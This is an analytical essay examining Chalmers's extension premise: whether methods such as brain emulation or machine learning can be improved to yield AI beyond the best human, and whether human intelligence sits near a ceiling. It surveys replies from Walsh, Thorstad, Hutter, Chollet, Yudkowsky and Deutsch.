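# Whether brain emulation or machine learning can take AI beyond human level

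## The argument that depends on an extendible method

A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used this idea to argue that machines will come to far exceed human intelligence. His argument needs a step from a machine about as intelligent as a person to one more intelligent than any person, and he thought this step depends on how people build the earlier machine. He doubted that a computer copy of a human brain would lead any further by itself, but he expected that a system produced by machine learning would. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so it matters whether he was right to treat the two differently.

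### Good's idea and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

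Chalmers turned this into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses three levels. Human-level AI (he writes simply "AI") is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is an artificial system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

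1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers cautiously takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Summaries sometimes lower the high bar he sets for AI+. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments about catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, defines AI+ as AI that surpasses most humans. A system could do that and still fall well short of the best human, so it would not be AI+ in the original sense.

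A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that superintelligence would be a bad thing and stop the research. The definition excludes cases in which nobody had the capacity. A government ban on training more capable systems would be a defeater, so it would not refute the extension premise. But the premise would be false if engineers were free to try and for decades nobody could find a way to improve on human-level AI. Chalmers concedes that limits on resources could be classed either as defeaters or as a lack of capacity.

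The argument also assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, setting aside whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything. He also stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. Readers who distrust the notion of general intelligence can substitute a particular ability, such as programming skill, if two conditions hold. People must be able to create systems with more of that ability than they have themselves, and systems with more of it must be proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Other abilities will then increase to the extent that they correlate with it.

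Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The other is that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and the emulation would be a human-level AI. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the original article, he made the argument from emulation primary and the argument from evolution secondary. But he did not expect emulation to lead beyond human level on its own, so his main argument that human-level AI will come gives no reason to think that AI+ will follow.

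The amplification premise draws on Good's reasoning and depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. This holds that if one system is, say, 10% more intelligent than another, it will also be about 10% better at designing intelligent systems. Most of the dispute about intelligence explosions concerns this thesis. The extension premise does not depend on it, because the designers at that stage can still be human.

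### Why everything rests on the method

Chalmers motivates the extension premise with an everyday fact about computing: whenever a computational product appears, technical advances soon make it obsolete. He expects the same of human-level AI. Spelled out, the argument has three steps and a conclusion:

- (i) If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
- (ii) If an extendible method produced it, people will soon after have the capacity to extend that method.
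- (iii) Extending the method will yield AI+.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, if there is human-level AI, there will soon after be AI+.

As Chalmers points out, steps (ii) and (iii) follow from the definition of an extendible method, so only step (i) is open to dispute. The whole empirical question is whether the method engineers actually use will be extendible. The argument itself cannot settle that, so Chalmers goes through the candidate methods.

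Biological reproduction is currently the standard method of creating human-level intelligence, and it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers remarks that having better sex does not make the babies geniuses. Genetic engineering might change that, but the example shows that a method can reliably reach human level without being easy to extend beyond it.

Brain emulation, meaning a computer simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its approximate behaviour, has a similar problem. Once the copy behaves like the original, adding detail makes it more like that person but no more intelligent. Chalmers allows that emulation could speed up the path to AI+ in other ways. People might run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. But in those cases emulation would only assist some other method that extends the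 AI's intelligence.

When restating the extension premise, Prinz (2012), one of the commentators, included brain simulations that work faster than human brains among his examples of an extended method. Under Chalmers's stipulation about speed, however, a faster copy of an average person still has only average intelligence.

Chalmers is more hopeful about the other three methods. Direct programming means writing the program for an AI from scratch, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world. Almost every program written so far could be improved in several respects, so this one should be improvable too, although he doubts that anyone will reach human-level AI this way. Machine learning means creating an initial system and a learning algorithm that lead to AI when exposed to the right sort of environment. He thinks people will likely soon be able to improve the algorithm and extend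 the learning process. Artificial evolution means breeding a population of AIs through variation and selection, and he thinks people will likely soon be able to improve the evolutionary algorithm and extend that process too.

The original article gives its judgement on machine learning in a single sentence, which Walsh (2016) quotes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* before asking why anyone should think it likely. He writes that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially rapid nor easy, and that algorithms often reach a limit on a task that no amount of tweaking can overcome. Deep learning had by then transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but getting better at recognising speech had not made it better at improving itself, and people had to think hard to make each improvement.

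This complaint is fair about only one of the two things Chalmers said people could do, which were to improve the algorithm and to extend the learning process. Walsh himself reports that the recent gains had come largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, and using these extends the learning process, or comes very close to doing so. His point that deep learning does not improve itself bears on the amplification premise, where machines take over the design work. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answers that point with Chalmers's induction over generations of machines and the proportionality thesis behind it, so its reply also bears on the amplification premise. Neither the point nor the reply settles whether people can push a learning method past human level. Walsh did not deny that they can. He predicted super-human AI within 30 or 40 years and disputed only the runaway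 growth after it.

### What a trained network is

The machine learning that matters most today uses neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes it as a group of connected, adaptable nodes, usually in layers, with one or more hidden layers between the input and the output. The most common kind of node still follows a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function f:

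output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The numbers w₁ to wₙ and b are the unit's weights. A large network has billions of weights or more, which together determine what it does.

Training is the process that sets the weights. They usually start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the answer is from the desired one, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the better direction and repeats the process with more examples, an enormous number of times. The engineers choose the training recipe, which consists of the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the learning algorithm, the data and the amount of computing power. They do not set the weights themselves, and usually could not say what any one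 weight is for.

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To continue a physics textbook or a line of computer code well, it has to learn a good deal about physics or programming, and such models are the basis of today's chatbots. Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of the desired answer. As Bales and colleagues explain, the designer does not specify how to carry out the task. The system attempts it, a reward signal measures how well it did, and the training process modifies the system to do better, over many rounds. A program can learn a game this way when its only feedback is whether it won.

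### The objection from opacity

A trained network looks less like an ordinary computer program, and more like an emulated brain, than the name "machine learning" suggests. The emulation works because somebody copied a working brain, while training found the weights that make the network work. In both cases the behaviour comes from a vast number of connection strengths that no person chose, and nobody can simply read a design from them. Such a network is opaque, and the objection is that it may be as hard to improve as the emulation. Its owners would have a human-level system but no idea which of its billions of numbers to change to get beyond that level.

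Some of Chalmers's own remarks support the comparison. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI "without much theoretical understanding", and that machine learning and artificial evolution need no self-knowledge either, since they can take a route quite different from that of human intelligence. This answers Aleksander's point, but it also treats emulation and learning alike, as methods that can succeed even when their users don't understand how the product works, and the objection is based on that lack of understanding.

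The objection does not seem to have been published in the philosophy journals, and it is best read as a generalisation of what Chalmers wrote about emulation. (Walsh's complaint was that learning algorithms are hard to improve, which would hold even if every network were perfectly legible.) The plainest versions are posts on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. One of them, *AI safety in the age of neural networks and Stanislaw Lem*, argues that even someone who can read a network's weights will not easily see how to change them for the better. To produce a more capable successor, a network would have to train a new one, at great expense and with a high chance of failure. The post concludes that self-improvement would be slow but might speed up later. In the comments, someone who expects future systems to be much less opaque than present ones names whole brain emulation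 as the clear exception, so others have already noticed the likeness between the two kinds of opacity.

A second post, *Is recursive self improvement relevant in the deep learning paradigm?*, bases its argument on how neural networks are produced. A search-like process selects them and nobody designs them, so they do not divide into neat modules that an engineer, or the system itself, could inspect and rewrite. The post argues against the older idea of "seed AI", a program that understands and rewrites its own source code. According to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, this was a top guess of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on intelligence explosions, before the rise of deep learning.

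One participant in the discussion of the second post argues that the post looks for improvement in the wrong place. On this view, people can edit the training recipe, which is like source code, whereas the weights are like the compiled code that a machine runs and programmers seldom touch. A reply in the same discussion expresses doubt that such edits can bring much more improvement. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, draws a related contrast between AI technology that improves through automated research and development and self-improvement inside a single opaque agent.

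The distinction matters because the extension premise does not require a machine that rewrites itself. It requires only that somebody, human or machine, can get a more intelligent system out of the method within decades. To count against Chalmers, then, the objection has to reach the recipe as well as the weights. It has to be true that changes to the architecture, the algorithm, the data or the computing power stop giving more intelligent networks somewhere around human level, or that nobody can find the changes that would. Whether that is so is largely a matter of evidence. A judge of the premise has to answer these questions:

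1. How large an improvement counts as extending a method beyond human level, given Chalmers's remark to one critic that a small, finite one is enough?
2. Is there room above human intelligence, or do humans sit at or near a limit, a possibility that Chalmers thought implausible but registered?
3. Can anyone extend brain emulation by changing the copy once it is faithful?
4. Can people improve an opaque network without understanding it?
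5. Do the gains from larger networks, more data and more computing power flatten out near human level?
6. Does a system that learns from human examples stop at human skill?
7. Can reinforcement learning, including play against copies of itself, carry a system further than its human examples do?
8. Can a system go on learning from data that it has generated itself, or does its quality decay?
9. In which fields have learned systems already passed the best humans?
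10. If the method that produces human-level AI turns out to have no easy continuation, would that AI help people to find a method that has one, as Chalmers expected?

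## What would count as extending a method beyond human level

Extending a method beyond human level means improving it until it produces AI+. Chalmers's definition of an extendible method is looser, requiring only that easy improvements yield more intelligent systems. Human-level AI need only match an average person, so a better version of the method might produce a system slightly cleverer than average, and every later version might stall below the best people. Such a method would meet the definition but never lead to AI+. For Chalmers's argument to work, the improvements have to cover the whole distance from the average person to the best one. How hard that is depends on choices the definition leaves open.

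### Which humans, and which kind of gain

"Human level" could mean the level of an average person, the best person or the best organisation. Chalmers chose the best person. He also set the baseline at current human standards and counted people with brain implants as artificial systems, so implants do not raise it. If the baseline were not fixed, it would rise slowly, because IQ scores increase by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect.

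The extension premise does not require a system to match an organisation, which is a much higher standard. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did what none of its scientists could have done alone, and a system slightly more intelligent than the most gifted of them would not have matched it.

A system can improve by thinking better, by working faster or by running in more copies. Chalmers does not count speed alone as extending a method, but the boundary is hard to draw. In his reply to the commentaries, he imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. This being might only do what the project could do, about 158 million times faster. Chalmers still places it many levels above humans, at least as far as humans are above dogs. He suggests that people can distinguish improvements in speed from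 improvements in the algorithm reasonably well, and can then stipulate which to call intelligence.

The stipulation affects how one should test a system. A faster copy of an average person will beat the original in a timed exam, so a test of quality has to give each of them as much time as they can use. Speed also has limits. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, borrows the point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that if only nine-tenths of a process can run faster, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

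Chalmers does not settle whether a large group of copies counts as a single, more intelligent system, though he thinks greater speed and numbers alone might produce a system very close to AI++. A thousand copies of an average person might all get stuck at the same point in a proof. If they do better by dividing the work and checking one another, the gain comes from organisation, so the fair comparison is with an organisation of people.

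### The method, its product and the cost of improving it

Chalmers applied the word "extendible" to methods, and a method can be much easier to improve than the system it produces. A finished neural network and an emulated brain are about equally hard to improve, which is the objection from opacity. But the methods differ, at least in principle, because engineers can alter a training recipe, while a better brain scan only gives a closer copy of the same person.

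If engineers replace both the architecture and the learning algorithm, one could say they have extended machine learning or switched to another method. Either description is compatible with Chalmers's extension premise, which requires only that a method that can't be extended should soon lead to one that can. When judging a particular method, it is sensible to count a change as an extension if the method's users already make changes of that kind.

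"Soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable. He put no figure on "easily". Progress can stay on schedule while taking more effort, as it did with computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that this continued from 1971 to 2014 although semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, because firms put in far more labour and capital. Chipmaking was therefore extendible on schedule for four decades, even as each doubling took more effort. The extension premise is about when AI+ will arrive, so time matters more than effort, provided that somebody can pay for the next step.

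An invented case shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Suppose a laboratory trains a neural network that thinks as well as an average adult, and nobody can improve it by editing its weights. After two years, new chips run it a thousand times faster. After fifteen years, a revised training recipe that costs fifty times as much produces a second network. This one thinks better than any living person, but not as well as the best research organisations. Each row of the table changes one choice and keeps the facts the same.

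| Choice | A reading on which the method passes | A reading on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Best person: the second network is better | Best organisation: the second network is worse |
| Kind of gain, judged after two years | Speed counts: the first network outpaces everyone | Only quality counts: the first network still thinks like an average adult |
| What people extend | The method: a new recipe gave a better network | The finished system: nobody could improve the first network |
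| Time and cost | Within decades, at a price somebody can pay | At roughly the original price |

Chalmers takes the best person as the benchmark, compares quality of thought, judges the method, and allows decades. By these standards, the laboratory's method has not passed after two years but has passed after fifteen. The standards are right for judging the extension premise, but gains in speed and in numbers are worth recording separately, since they could matter a great deal in practice.

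### Gains that shrink

The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of the commentators on Chalmers's article, doubted that improvements would go on for long enough. As Chalmers reports the objection, a series of increases will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers had already described such a case, in which an increase of 10% leads to one of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the starting system has an intelligence of 1, the gains multiply to

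1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

The first generation reaches 1.10, the second 1.155 and the third about 1.184. No generation ever gets past a total gain of about 21%.

Whether that is enough depends on the target. Suppose the starting system is as intelligent as an average person. If the most intelligent human is at 1.15 on the same scale, the second generation is AI+. If the most intelligent human is at 1.5, the series never reaches AI+. In both cases AI++ is out of reach if it requires something like a hundred times human intelligence, which is Chalmers's example. Steady gains of 10% would pass that mark in 49 generations, provided each gain is 10% of the previous generation's level. Thorstad distinguishes this relative growth from absolute growth. If every generation added the same 0.1, reaching a hundred would take 990 generations.

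Gains can also shrink with each generation while the total still grows without limit. This happens if the first generation gains 10%, the second half of 10%, the third a third of 10%, and so on. But a hundredfold increase would then take more than 10¹⁹ generations, so in practice this series is no more use for reaching AI++ than the one with a ceiling.

Chalmers's formal answer to McDermott is that his own argument for superintelligence already excludes such a series, because it counts a new system as the next step only if it exceeds its predecessor by at least a fixed amount δ. This is correct but achieves little, since McDermott can deny that there will always be a next step, and Chalmers accepts that one can question this. His answer to McDermott's further claim, that no method is extendible without limit, is more useful. Chalmers replies that the extension premise never needed such a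 method, because "small finite extendibility is enough". He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, and does not expect any single method to lead all the way from AI to AI++.

The reply succeeds against McDermott, provided that "small" covers the gap between an average person and the best one. Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis supports the same division. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He grants that this may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, but it does threaten research that is supposed to carry AI many orders of magnitude further. So a reader could accept Thorstad's whole case against superintelligence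 and still expect AI+.

### Whether computational complexity sets the limit

McDermott (2012) also made a mathematical argument, claiming in *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. An example is deciding whether some route through n cities is shorter than a given length. It is easy to add up the distances along a proposed route, but the number of possible routes quickly becomes enormous as n grows.

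The route problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and P and NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, any algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem must take more than polynomial time, which can be far longer. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

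Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, describe McDermott's formalisation of an extendible method. Each step of improvement must produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and the size must grow from step to step. A method that could continue this way forever would solve NP-complete problems efficiently, so no such method exists if P ≠ NP. Muehlhauser and Salamon reply that an intelligence explosion does not require this kind of improvement, because a program only has to outperform people, who have no efficient way of solving large NP-complete problems either.

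The reply is stronger for AI+, which requires a much smaller improvement than an explosion does. P ≠ NP would also not rule out fast solutions to problems of a realistic size. The blog post *Make A Trillion Dollars* (2021) points out that an algorithm can take exponential time and still be efficient on real problems. For example, an algorithm that needs 2 to the power n/1000 steps needs only about a thousand steps when n is 10,000. McDermott's theorem does not place a limit near human level, though complexity theory may well limit what any intelligence can do.

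### If intelligence is not a single quantity

A 10% gain in intelligence makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale that allows multiplication. Bales and colleagues point out that levels of intelligence might only be ordered, so that one system could be more intelligent than another but not 1.1 times as intelligent. Nobody could then formulate the proportionality thesis, on which the amplification premise depends. This problem affects the extension premise much less, because calling a system AI+ only ranks it above the most intelligent human, which requires no more than an order.

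Chalmers concedes that if his argument for AI++ succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. For example, systems that score 2, 4, 8 and 16 double each time, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence.

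Thorstad shows how badly a convenient measure of intelligence can go wrong. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to transistor count, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He asks anyone who claims this to explain what they mean by intelligence. Changing the scale doesn't affect whether a system counts as AI+, though, because a change that preserves the order of systems can't move one from below the best human to above.

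AI+ would face a more serious problem if systems could not even be ranked in a single order of intelligence. A system might be better than every human at proving theorems but worse than most at negotiating, and there might be no fact about whether it or a given human is more intelligent overall. *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post, reports that one commentator on Chalmers suggested human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode.

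This is the situation for which Chalmers replaces intelligence with a particular capacity, such as programming ability. In his formal version, G is a measure of that capacity, and G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. The argument then goes as follows:

1. People can create a system with more of the capacity than they have, so G′(people) is greater than G(people). Call the new system AI₁, and suppose that it has δ times as much G as people have, where δ is greater than 1.
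2. G strictly tracks G′. This means that a system with δ times as much G as another also has at least δ times as much G′. So AI₁ can create AI₂, with at least δ times as much G as AI₁.
3. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level.

People may care more about some other capacity H, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers requires only that H loosely track G, meaning that a large enough increase in G will bring about any given level of H. In his example, H increases a hundredfold only when G increases a thousandfold, which would take 73 generations if G grew 10% each generation.

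The choice of G matters because a more intelligent person or system may not be better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He writes that a relatively small difference in design capacity made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less able to design such systems. He adds that a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about later growth.

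Both criticisms concern steps 2 and 3, but the extension premise needs only step 1. That step can be judged for one capacity at a time, so even if intelligence is a bag of tricks, people can ask whether a method improves each trick beyond the level of the best human. The answer might be yes for programming and no for practical judgement, in which case anyone judging the method would have to say which capacities they meant.

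### The superteacher

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience said that what holds for designing machines might also hold for teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. He defined a superteacher as a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would leave current education far behind.

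Hardly anyone expects this to happen, so the parody must have a flaw, and Chalmers considers two possibilities. The extension premise may fail, because people can train ordinary teachers but it is not obvious that any simple extension of that training would produce a superteacher. The amplification premise may also fail, because it is not clear that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

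The parody is a useful check on general arguments for extendibility, such as the argument that people usually manage to improve their techniques. People improve their teaching techniques too, but teachers cannot enlarge the capacity of their students' brains. Anyone who claims that a method of building AI is extendible therefore has to name something that its users can change and teachers cannot, such as the size of a network, and show that changing it still improves the system's thinking once it has reached human level.

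## Whether there is room above human intelligence

Nobody can extend a method of building AI far beyond human level if humans are already close to the highest intelligence possible. Chalmers found this implausible but conceded that opponents of the extension premise could appeal to it. A ceiling near human level could take several forms:

- an absolute maximum of intelligence, with humans close to it
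- a local maximum, so that more intelligent systems could exist but no easy path leads to them from systems like people
- a threshold of universality, which humans have crossed and above which thinkers differ only in speed and memory
- a limit in the tasks themselves, because some outcomes depend so much on chance that nobody could do much better than trained people

A person can believe in any one of these without the others, and evidence against one may leave the rest standing.

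### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Some activities have a best possible performance. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which a player with an optimal strategy never loses and no intelligence could play better. *The Singularity May Be Near* mentions checkers, which computer scientists have solved completely. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to follow every line of play to its end, but that would take far more computation than anyone could perform. Chess players can therefore keep approaching the maximum but never reach it.

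Hutter thinks the same may be true of intelligence in general. He and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and proposed a measure of it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. With suitably scaled rewards, the total lies between 0 and 1.

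AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power, but its score is an upper bound on the score of any agent that a computer can run.

Knowing that a bound exists leaves open how far below it humans are and how much the remaining distance matters. Hutter shows the second point by converting a score I into 1/(1 − I), which turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. Both scales rank systems in the same order, but progress slows to nothing on the first scale and grows without limit on the second. He finds the first scale more natural for chess but is less sure about life in general, because a tiny advantage might decide who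 survives or gains power, as split seconds decide a race.

Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out. He doubts it because dogs are more intelligent than worms, and humans more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that the series should end with humans. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper bound on intelligence so recently. Both arguments rest on the lack of any reason to expect humans to be at the limit, and they carry moderate weight. Chess provides firmer evidence, but only about one activity. The best human players had centuries of study to draw on, and computers still became much better than them.

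Hutter also considers the possibility that humans are close to the maximum intelligence. More advanced minds could then differ from people only in speed and in the information available to them. People could record a society of such minds, play the recording in slow motion and understand what was happening.

### Whether humans are at a local maximum

Every small change to the design of human intelligence might make it worse, even though a very different design would be much better. In the same way, a climber who only walks uphill may end up on a small hill and never reach the mountain behind it.

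Chalmers has two replies. The first is that a system as complicated as a mind can change in an enormous number of ways, so it is unlikely that all of them would make it worse. This would be persuasive if the human brain were a random design, but natural selection has been improving it for a very long time and may have used up the easy improvements. His second reply is better. Designers can notice a promising design that is quite different from the current one and go straight to it instead of moving in small steps, which he calls "hill-leaping".

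The best support for the idea of a local maximum comes from biology, because a brain is hard to enlarge or speed up. The human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. Signals travel at around 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres and about one metre per second in the thinnest. A larger brain has longer connections and therefore longer delays, unless it also has thicker fibres, which take up space. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which already makes human birth unusually difficult.

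These limits on the brain don't apply to machines. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Signals in a cable travel about two million times faster than in the fastest nerves, and childbirth doesn't limit the size of a computer. Machines have other limits, since chips overheat and sit idle much of the time until data arrives from other chips, but there is no reason to expect these limits to take effect at human level. The freedom to add hardware matters. Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible in a society of simulated minds with a fixed amount of computing power, even if their algorithms improve.

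François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, saw further signs of a limit in brains. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. He also suggested that it may be no coincidence that people with very high IQs are more likely to have certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked why coordination problems had not prevented humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. On mental illness, he wrote that any biological system is more likely to break down outside the range natural selection has prepared it for, and that unusually clever chimpanzees would probably have more disorders too.

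That last reply is a bigger concession than it seems, because a design at a local maximum would also start to fail when pushed a little further. But it would be a maximum for evolution, which has to work through small changes to living animals. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection never gave an animal steel bones or wheels, because no series of small improvements leads to them, while engineers build skyscrapers and cars.

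Chalmers also mentions the possibility that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but that humans can only create systems up to their own level. This too would be a coincidence. It differs from the other claims because building a system more intelligent than humans would refute it directly, whichever theory of intelligence turned out to be correct.

### Unused potential in human biology

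Differences between people are evidence about how much room there is above human intelligence, but they are easy to misread. Chollet argued that if a person's brain determined what problems they could solve, people with the highest IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky replied that humans vary far too little for this to show anything about larger differences. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and it could not have contained a complicated new mechanism.

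The reason is sexual reproduction. Suppose that a mental mechanism needs ten genes to work, and that half the population has each gene. The chance that a given person has all ten is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The complete mechanism therefore appears so seldom that natural selection has little opportunity to favour it. Complicated mechanisms have to be nearly universal in a species, so even a genius has the same basic design as everyone else. We can learn little from the achievements of the cleverest people about what a different design could do.

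The physicist Stephen Hsu has made a case that even the existing design has a great deal of unused potential. Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower cognitive ability very slightly, and every person inherits a mixture of favourable and unfavourable ones. In 2014 he estimated that someone with the favourable version of every variant might be around 100 standard deviations above average. (On an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points.)

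A simplified calculation shows why the number is so large. Suppose that 10,000 variants matter equally, that the favourable version of each is as common as the unfavourable one, and that everyone inherits two copies of each. The average person then has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000. The standard deviation is √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71 copies. Someone with all 20,000 is 10,000 copies, or about 141 standard deviations, above average. If ability follows a normal distribution, the most able of eight billion living people is probably only a little more than six standard deviations above average.

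The estimate depends on small effects that probably would not keep adding up so far outside the range in which anyone has observed them. Genetic variants that each help ordinary people slightly may interfere with one another when thousands occur together, and the resulting brain might need more energy or a larger skull. But if only a tenth of the calculated effect remained, the person would still be about 14 standard deviations above average. On that assumption, human biology allows intelligence well above that of the most intelligent living person, and any fundamental limit would have to be higher still.

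### Universality, speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, no being could surpass humans the way humans surpass mice, because mice are not universal explainers and there is no higher level of understanding to reach. A machine could still think faster or remember more, but people could make up for that with computers and notebooks.

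The theory of computation seems to support the same conclusion. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can calculate exactly what a Turing machine can. *The Singularity May Be Near* cites this equivalence as the reason some experts consider the human level special, in reply to Walsh's charge that they are merely flattering their own species. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) defends a physical version of the thesis, that no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Even a machine with all the resources of the universe could at most solve a problem more efficiently.

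There could still be much room above humans, because the thesis assumes a person with unlimited time, and in practice the time a problem takes matters enormously. At one step per second, a person would need about 32 years without sleep to do a calculation of a billion steps, which a modern processor does in about a second. Every general-purpose computer is universal in the same sense, given enough memory, but people still replace old computers with faster ones.

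Universal machines can differ in more than speed and memory, because two programs on the same computer can use different methods. To sort a million names, a program that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. A better algorithm needs about 20 million, which makes it 25,000 times more efficient on the same hardware. Similarly, Hutter argues that extra computing power produces better decisions only if the algorithm uses it well. On realistic learning problems, many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible result.

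Deutsch's claim is about explanation as well as calculation, so a reply about sorting does not refute it. He may well be right that people could eventually follow any explanation a superhuman machine gave them. But following a proof is much easier than finding one. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, a machine would be more intelligent than the best scientists if it regularly found explanations that they could only follow afterwards.

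Walsh argued that a dog whose brain ran much faster would still not play chess, so speed alone doesn't produce intelligence. This fits Deutsch's picture of a threshold. Yampolskiy replied that nobody knows whether such a dog could play chess, since its neural network is similar to a human's and might learn a decent game over thousands of years of training. If Yampolskiy is right, the threshold is less sharp than Deutsch's argument requires. But if Walsh is right, minds differ in something besides speed, and someone has to explain why no mind could surpass humans in that respect. Deutsch would answer that universality does not come in degrees. This is a good answer about what minds can do in principle, but the extension premise is about what they can do in practice.

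Even if machines can gain only speed and memory, AI+ may still be possible, because a system that can hold a thousand-page argument in memory all at once has gained more than speed.

### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

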